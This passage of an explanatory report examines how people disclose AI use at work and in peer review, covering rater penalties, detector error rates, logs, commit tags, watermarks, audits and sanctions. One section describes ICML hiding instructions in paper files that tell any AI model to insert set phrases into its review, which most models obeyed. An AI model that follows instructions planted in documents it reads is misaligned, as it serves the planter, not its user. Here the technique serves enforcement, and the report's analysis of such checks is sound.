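Participants who read the enthusiastic version were more likely to suspect "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, and thought the creator less competent. The extent of AI involvement made the largest difference, though each experiment used a different text, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Someone who relied heavily on AI probably can't avoid a penalty just by describing that use well.

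The 266 participants exclude 52 people who didn't perceive the wording as the researchers intended, but including them gave similar results. More importantly, every version disclosed AI use, so the experiments can't show whether a well-written disclosure does as well as saying nothing.

The crowdfunding and news results may conflict less than they seem. Wang and Liang tried to change how clearly a text described AI use without changing much else, whereas the detailed news notice told readers about more AI use. The notice also included general phrases about transparency and responsible innovation, which could have sounded like public relations. If so, a disclosure should be specific about the work and leave out statements about the author's values, but nobody has tested that combination directly.

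The software company Atlassian also tested different reasons for using AI in its 2026 workplace experiment. Participants rated a colleague who had summarised a business proposal in an email. When the colleague said that AI use was "supporting the team and client", 56% rated the colleague's effort favourably and 51% would recommend the colleague for an important project. When the colleague said that AI "saved me time", the figures were 45% and 43%. Both versions did worse than saying nothing about AI, a result that does little to serve Atlassian's commercial interest in making AI acceptable at work. The team-focused reason might help an employee's reputation a little, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check.

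### Showing AI use to the checker and not the rater

An organisation could send the disclosure to the person who checks the work and keep it from the person who decides on pay, promotion or admission. Better wording can't fully resolve the conflict between using a disclosure to check the work and using it to judge the person who made it.

The case for separating the rater and checker roles is inferred from other findings. Raters often think less of people who use AI even when the work is identical, and freelancers in Almog's experiment relied less on accurate AI advice when an evaluator could see this. Removing the disclosure from the rater's file should prevent the first problem and might reduce the second. But no experiment described here has randomly assigned workplaces to separate the two roles and measured whether people disclosed more or checkers found more faults.

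Existing proposals don't fully separate checking a paper from scoring it. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a field on the submission form where authors disclose AI use in tasks for which disclosure is mandatory. Reviewers and area chairs would read it, but they also score the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi also propose hiding disclosures of language help during review, because an author who reports using AI for translation may reveal that English isn't their first language. That protects authors from a known bias, but translation can introduce errors, so someone should still check the translated passages.

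A disclosure is easiest to keep separate from the rating when an AI model does the rating. Some AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers whose authors disclosed an agent's work. A conference could prevent this by removing the disclosure before the model rates the paper and giving the disclosure to a human checker. If the model also checks for errors, it could do that afterwards in a separate step, with the disclosure restored.

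Keeping a disclosure with the checker is harder with people. In a small department everyone may know who used AI, and staff who doubt that the disclosure will stay private have little reason to be candid. The department should therefore put in writing who can read disclosures and for what purpose. Raters sometimes have a legitimate reason to ask about AI, for example when a report is meant to show that an engineer is ready for a senior post. They could ask her to explain and defend the recommendation in person, which would tell them more about her ability than a list of the tools she used.

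### Revealing AI use after a first score

If one person has to do both jobs, the organisation can delay disclosing what the AI did until the reviewer has read the work and submitted a score. After making the checks the disclosure suggests, the reviewer may lower the score for a fault in the work, but has to name the fault.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, reported in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as apology letters, diary entries and equipment tutorials, and to rate the author of each. They then highlighted some sentences, said AI had written or edited them, and asked for the ratings again. The stated share of AI text varied from 0% to 100%, though a model had written all of it. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability generally fell after the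 disclosure, most for personal and social writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

The results show why the first score has to be final unless the reviewer finds a fault. If reviewers can freely revise it, they will probably just apply the penalty later. But Nakano and colleagues didn't test whether making the first score final leads to fairer decisions. Participants also learned the purpose of the study after their first rating, so they may have suspected AI when they read the later texts. Reviewers who know that a disclosure is coming might also suspect AI as they read.

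Delaying the disclosure also makes checking harder, because a reviewer who doesn't know which parts AI wrote can't concentrate on them in the first reading and may not have time for a second. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated media, most participants wanted the label before the content, though a few wanted it afterwards so that it wouldn't bias them. For a report on flood pumps, where a missed error could be dangerous, it makes more sense to show the disclosure first and have someone else write the appraisal. Delay is better suited to a competition or conference, where small differences in scores decide who gets in.

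| Arrangement | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The checker sees the disclosure and the rater doesn't | Whether labels lower ratings, and whether people use less AI when an evaluator can see it | That separation makes people more candid or improves checking |
| The reviewer sees it after a first score | Whether readers lower their ratings after a disclosure | That fixing the first score is fairer and leaves enough time to check |
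| The venue hides language help during review | No direct test | That hiding it protects authors who write in a second language |
| Readers see one line and can open the details | Which kind of notice readers say they prefer | That it preserves trust and still informs those who need to know |

### One report, three disclosures

Suppose a model drafted chapter 2 of the engineer's pump report and wrote the script that counts pump failures. It also suggested leaving out breakdowns from before a refit in 2016, and she agreed. She has checked most of this work but not all of it. She could write:

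> I used AI in preparing this report.

This is true, but the head of department can't act on it. If most of his engineers use AI, he would have assumed as much. It may not protect her either, because he is free to imagine that a model wrote everything. Alternatively, she could write:

> I used advanced AI tools to support the team and give the city a faster, richer analysis. I carefully reviewed all outputs and take full responsibility.

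This version accepts responsibility, as most of the researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed would expect. The mention of the team might help her reputation, while the praise for the tools might hurt it. As a guide to checking, it is worse than the first version. It tells the head of department that she has reviewed everything, which isn't true, and he may spend his time elsewhere. A third version is longer but much more useful:

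> A model drafted chapter 2 from my notes and wrote the script that counts pump failures. It also suggested leaving out breakdowns from before the 2016 refit, and I agreed after reading the refit records. I looked up every source in chapter 2. I compared the failure counts with the maintenance log for pumps 1 to 4, but not for pumps 5 and 6, whose records are on paper. The recommendation is mine and I can explain it.

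The head of department now knows to compare the counts for pumps 5 and 6 with the paper records and to ask her why the earlier breakdowns don't matter. The statement leaves out the model's name and version. He doesn't need them to check this report, but the department should keep them on file.

The admission about pumps 5 and 6 could count against her if he also writes her appraisal. She can remove that risk by finishing the check before she submits the report, which would also be better for the city. If she can't, another engineer could receive the disclosure and finish the check. The published report could include a single line saying that AI helped with parts of it, with a link to the full statement.

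The department could test the three versions on its own reviewers. It would put a known error in the failure count for pump 6 of a sample report, give each reviewer one version at random, and record how many find the error and how they rate the engineer. If the third version helps reviewers find the error but lowers her rating, the department has good reason to separate the checking of reports from the appraisal of engineers.

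## Checking disclosures and responding to false ones

Suppose the engineer writes "I used AI only for grammar" on a pump report, when an agent did the analysis and wrote the draft. Her head of department can check this in several ways, but each shows something different, and most depend on someone else's cooperation.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The wording resembles a model's | Nobody |
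| Edit history or tool log | What happened inside the software that kept the record | The maker, or whoever runs the software |
| Tag on a code change | Someone declared that AI took part | The contributor, the toolmaker and whoever merges the code |
| Content credentials | Who signed a file's history, and whether the file has changed since | Toolmakers and everyone who passes the file on |
| Watermark | The text came from a marked system or a marked document | The AI developer, or whoever prepared the document |
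| Questioning the maker | Whether she understands the work | The maker, and an expert with time to question her |

### What detectors get right and wrong

Detectors have become very good at telling fully AI-generated text from text that a person wrote alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

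A detector that makes no mistakes in a test can still make some later. If it wrongly flags none of *n* human texts, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). For 9,687 texts, that is 0.03%, or about 15 wrongful flags in 50,000. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives for Pangram or its competitor GPTZero, but it tested only 200 human texts, so the rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 750 wrongful flags in 50,000.

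A detector's false positive rate also depends on the choice of threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely labelled human essays "AI". Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised its false positive rate tenfold.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished is much harder to classify. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. In the harder part of the test, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. For human reviews that no model had touched, the figures were 0% and 1%. The best of the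 three open-source detectors wrongly flagged 4.6% of polished reviews and caught only about 70% of fully AI-generated ones.

An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged also depended on which model she used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. It flagged none of 100 reviews corrected with Grammarly. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids drafting. They tested Pangram 3.0. Desai and colleagues didn't score version 4.1 on polished text because that version defines AI editing differently, so the current error rate could be higher or lower.

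It may help to ask a model who came up with the ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99.3% of texts where a model had written or polished the prose. That accuracy is closer to what a polishing rule requires, but a 0.7% error rate would still produce 350 wrongful accusations among 50,000 polished reviews. When people had put a model's ideas into their own words, Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's 98% of the time, while another leading model did so only 30% of the time. Those texts were stories, and a judgment about pumps taken from a model may leave fewer traces.

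Checking text this way also puts privacy at risk. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could identify the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews, so an organiser who only wanted to check for AI could end up unmasking reviewers. People who deliberately disguise AI text can often make it harder to detect, so detectors mostly catch people who take little care to hide it.

### From error rates to accusations

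Even a low error rate harms many people when a detector checks everyone. If 50,000 reviewers each write one review without AI, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% wrongly flags 250 of them.

Whether a flag is probably right also depends on how many people broke the rule:

innocent share of those flagged = (1 − *v*) × *f* ÷ [(1 − *v*) × *f* + *v* × *t*]

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) works through an example with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of other authors. If 5% of authors broke the rule, the detector flags 800 violators and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% did, it flags 160 violators and 198 innocent authors, so most of those flagged did nothing wrong. An editor can correct for these errors when estimating how common AI use is, but the correction doesn't show which of the flagged authors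 are innocent.

One remedy is to flag a reviewer only when two detectors agree. If their errors were independent, two detectors with false positive rates of 0.5% would together flag about one of the 50,000 innocent reviewers instead of 250. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that scores from both Pangram and GPTZero rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary (correlations of about 0.3), so the two detectors may wrongly flag some of the same formal writers. Requiring agreement also means missing more AI text. Russell and colleagues ran both detectors on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human.

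ICLR (2026) used two detectors for its 2026 conference, but only to alert area chairs to reviews that both classified as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then judged the quality of each review themselves. This is a sensible use of detectors because a false alarm takes some of a chair's time but doesn't automatically penalize the reviewer.

### Edit histories and tool logs

An edit history can clear someone, which a detector score can hardly do. In 2026 NeurIPS required position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. It asked for a version history for each of 123 suspect papers, with three checkpoints: before AI editing, just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. Authors had to show that AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes.

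An innocent author may have no version history, for example because she drafted on paper or in software that doesn't save one. Even a complete history shows only when words entered a document, not who thought of them.

Tool logs can be more conclusive, since they may include the request itself. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest giving reviewers an approved AI tool that keeps records, and note that NeurIPS already restricts reviewers to a model it has approved. If the engineer's department did this, its log could show that she had asked an agent to analyse the pump failures. An empty log would prove much less, because she could have used another tool. Logs also reveal half-formed ideas and confidential material, so the department should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

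Logs are often incomplete. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 code repositories with a median of only eight logged AI sessions each. Where logs exist, they can show mistakes that don't appear in the finished code because an agent fixed them before anyone saved the code.

### Tags on code changes

Programmers save their work in commits, each with a short message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that an agent may list itself as a commit's author or co-author, add a line such as "Generated by", or leave no mark.

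The tags are easy to lose or get wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git, the system that stores most commits, doesn't authenticate them, so anyone can name any co-author. Combining several commits into one can also drop the tags. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular code editor's default setting for crediting the Copilot assistant changed in three consecutive releases.

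A missing AI tag is weak evidence of concealment. AI wrote all the code in the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried an AI tag. In the early sessions, the agents used the computer's default account. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) inspected 200 pull requests that a large dataset hadn't flagged as agents' work and found signs of AI authorship in 5.5%.

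Software can't reliably identify agents' commits once their tags are missing. Horikawa and colleagues removed the tags from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to find the agents' work. The best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time. But agents had written only about 6% of the commits, so at most a third of those it flagged had carried an agent's tag. The share that agents actually wrote may be somewhat higher, since some untagged commits probably also came from agents. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that only disclosure can identify which commits an agent wrote, and recommend that tools record this when the programmer saves the code.

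### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits a file attaches a record of what it did and signs the record cryptographically. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. A valid credential shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since, but the signer could still have recorded something false. Credentials are also easily lost, for example when someone copies a paragraph into a new document, so a missing credential proves very little.

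A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours them. Someone with the key can count the green words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones by chance, and the chance of using at least 130 is below 1 in 50,000. The pattern is harder to detect in short or heavily edited passages, and it is present only if the AI developer added it.

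Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia include both methods among the evidence a conference could use, but give no error rates for either. Both may become more common now that the EU requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks to their output.

In 2026, the conference ICML used a different kind of watermark, which didn't need an AI developer's help. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file telling any AI model to include two phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review written under the AI ban at one in 10,000, and a person checked every flag.

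This is much stronger evidence than a detector score, but it catches fewer people. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The method mainly caught reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in its answer, which helps explain why the conference caught so few of those who broke the ban.

### Asking the maker to explain the work

The head of department could also ask the engineer to explain her report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version of this for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help, as in an oral exam. To pass, the team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves, and be familiar with the results. If they failed, that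 work would stop until they could explain it.

The proposal comes with no trial results, so nobody knows how often auditors would pass people who don't understand their work or fail those who do. The audit would also test whether people understand the work, not whether they wrote it. An engineer who has studied an agent's report carefully could pass, while someone who wrote every word a year ago might have forgotten the details. That is mostly an advantage for accountability, since the city needs someone who can defend the report. But an engineer could pass even after falsely claiming to have used AI "only for grammar".

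Audits take an expert's time, so a department would probably have to sample reports. If it audits a random 5% and an engineer writes ten reports a year, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of auditing at least one of hers that year. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. That extra care could be worth more to the city than catching a false disclosure.

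### Why AI use doesn't prove a broken rule

A detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, but most rules depend on other things, such as what the AI did, who used it and what they disclosed. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other writes every word of her review but pastes the confidential paper into a consumer chatbot, which most conferences forbid. The detector is more likely to flag the first reviewer.

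Disclosure rules also differ between conferences. In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose routine language editing by a model, but NeurIPS's main conference did not. Even proof that a model had edited a paper would therefore show a violation only at ICLR, and only if the author hadn't disclosed it.

Evidence shows that a disclosure is false only if it contradicts what the person wrote. If the engineer disclosed that a model drafted chapter 2, a flag on chapter 2 confirms her statement. If she wrote "only for grammar", a flag could still be a false alarm caused by polishing, but a log showing that an agent planned the analysis would contradict her. Vague statements such as "AI assisted with this report" are hard to disprove because they fit nearly any evidence, so asking specific questions makes disclosures easier to check as well as more useful.

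Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that an organisation decide, before it sees any cases, what rate of false accusations it will tolerate. They also want the accused to see what the organisation tested and how uncertain the result is. An accused person can respond to a specific finding, such as a log entry recording that an agent produced table 3, but not to a bare score of 0.87.

### When hiding pays

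As with lost trust, someone who cares only about the consequences for themselves gains from disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above *D* ÷ *E*, where *D* is the harm to them from disclosing and *E* is the harm from exposure, including any punishment. If exposure is twice as bad for them as disclosure, the chance has to exceed 50%. If the chance is 5%, exposure has to be more than twenty times as bad as disclosure for them to gain from disclosing.

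Suppose the engineer would lose 10 points of goodwill by disclosing her AI use and 20 if she were caught hiding it, and the chance of being caught is 5%. Hiding it then loses her 1 point on average. The department could make disclosure the better choice by raising the chance of being caught above 50%, raising the loss from being caught above 200 points, or cutting the loss from disclosing below 1 point. Each is a tenfold change, so this calculation alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

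The comparison changes if she dislikes lying. Suppose a false statement would cause her 4 more points of discomfort, whether or not anyone found out. She would then lose 5 points by hiding. Halving the loss from disclosure would make the two options equal, and any further cut would make disclosure the better choice. Doubling either the chance of exposure or the loss from it would raise the loss from hiding only to 6, still well below the 10 she would lose by disclosing. When exposure is unlikely, making disclosure less harmful therefore has a much larger effect on people who are reluctant to lie.

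Reducing the penalty for disclosure may also be easier in practice than raising the chance of exposure. Raising that chance to 50% would mean closely investigating about half of all reports or monitoring how everyone works. Sending disclosures to the person who checks the work, and not to the person who decides on promotions, mainly requires a change of procedure, though its effect on the penalty is still untested.

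The best argument for harsh sanctions is that they are easy to announce and can deter people even when few are caught. But they also punish people who are wrongly implicated. If there were 250 false accusations and each punishment did twenty times as much harm as a disclosure, innocent people would bear as much harm as 5,000 disclosures would cause. This objection has little force when the evidence is as strong as ICML's watermark.

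Harsh sanctions may also be reasonable where disclosure would unavoidably hurt the person making it, provided the rule is clear and the proof is strong. For example, a student would have to admit that a model answered her exam, or a reviewer that he broke a ban. Such sanctions can still lead people to hide their AI use more carefully, and Kim and colleagues cite an argument that prohibitions mainly give people an incentive to conceal.

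### Correction, amnesty, rejection and bans

The mildest response to a false statement is to correct it and recheck the work. This suits honest mistakes, such as forgetting that a model wrote a script. The correction should describe what the AI did, so readers know where to look for errors.

An amnesty encourages people to correct a statement before anyone catches them. It needs careful pricing, because people will wait if late disclosure costs no more than disclosing on time. If *L* is the cost of late disclosure and *q* is the remaining chance of exposure, an amnesty should satisfy

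*D* < *L* < *q* × *E*

If *D* is 2 points, *E* is 40 and *q* is 20%, the penalty for late disclosure should be between 2 and 8 points. For example, the engineer might have to recheck the report in her own time but face no disciplinary action.

None of the three conferences describes an amnesty in its account of these cases. Agarwal and colleagues thanked reviewers who admitted violations after ICML punished them, but mention no reduced penalty. NeurIPS let authors withdraw the 123 suspect papers instead of supplying evidence, which spared them an appeal, but they still lost their submissions.

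Rejection is the best-documented sanction, and the conferences based it on very different evidence. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers, or 18.4% of submissions, mainly because of their Pangram scores. It normally rejected a paper without appeal if Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text. The threshold fell to 80% if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as several solo-authored papers from the same person, and to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared any. The 50% threshold accounted for 22 rejections.

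The lower threshold gives people who used AI a reason to say so, but it also puts truthful authors who used none at greater risk. Saha and colleagues point out that polishing alone is unlikely to get half of a long paper flagged if errors in different passages are independent. But the errors aren't independent if an author's style triggers the detector throughout. NeurIPS found that none of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT was above 50%, which is reassuring but still compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 2%. Authors who deny using AI should therefore have a chance to appeal.

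ICLR was more cautious. It had announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. At least three people checked each paper with suspect references, and authors could appeal. This approach punishes faults that anyone can verify, but it misses undisclosed AI use that leaves no obvious error.

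ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its AI ban. The evidence was strong, but the punishment was uneven. Co-authors who had broken no rule could also lose their paper. Another 108 flagged reviewers lost no papers because they weren't the designated reviewer for an active submission. ICML also deleted all 795 offending reviews and removed from its pool the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

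A ban from one organisation can affect how others treat a person. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference keeps the names of people who violated its ethics standards and may share them with other conferences or journals on request. A mistaken finding could do lasting damage, so an organisation needs better evidence to ban someone than to ask them for an explanation.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose responses that become more severe as the evidence gets stronger, with human review before any sanction. The engineer's department could adapt this as follows.

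| What the department knows | Response |
|---|---|
| A detector flagged the report, but her statement could be true | Ask her what the AI did and how she checked it, without penalty |
| She corrected the statement before anyone asked | Recheck the affected parts and record the correction |
| A log contradicts her statement, and she has had a chance to explain | Return the report, check her other recent ones and give a formal warning |
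| She has repeatedly made false statements, or invented readings | Start disciplinary proceedings and stop relying on her unsupported word |

Someone other than her head of department should hear any appeal, since he may have approved the report himself.
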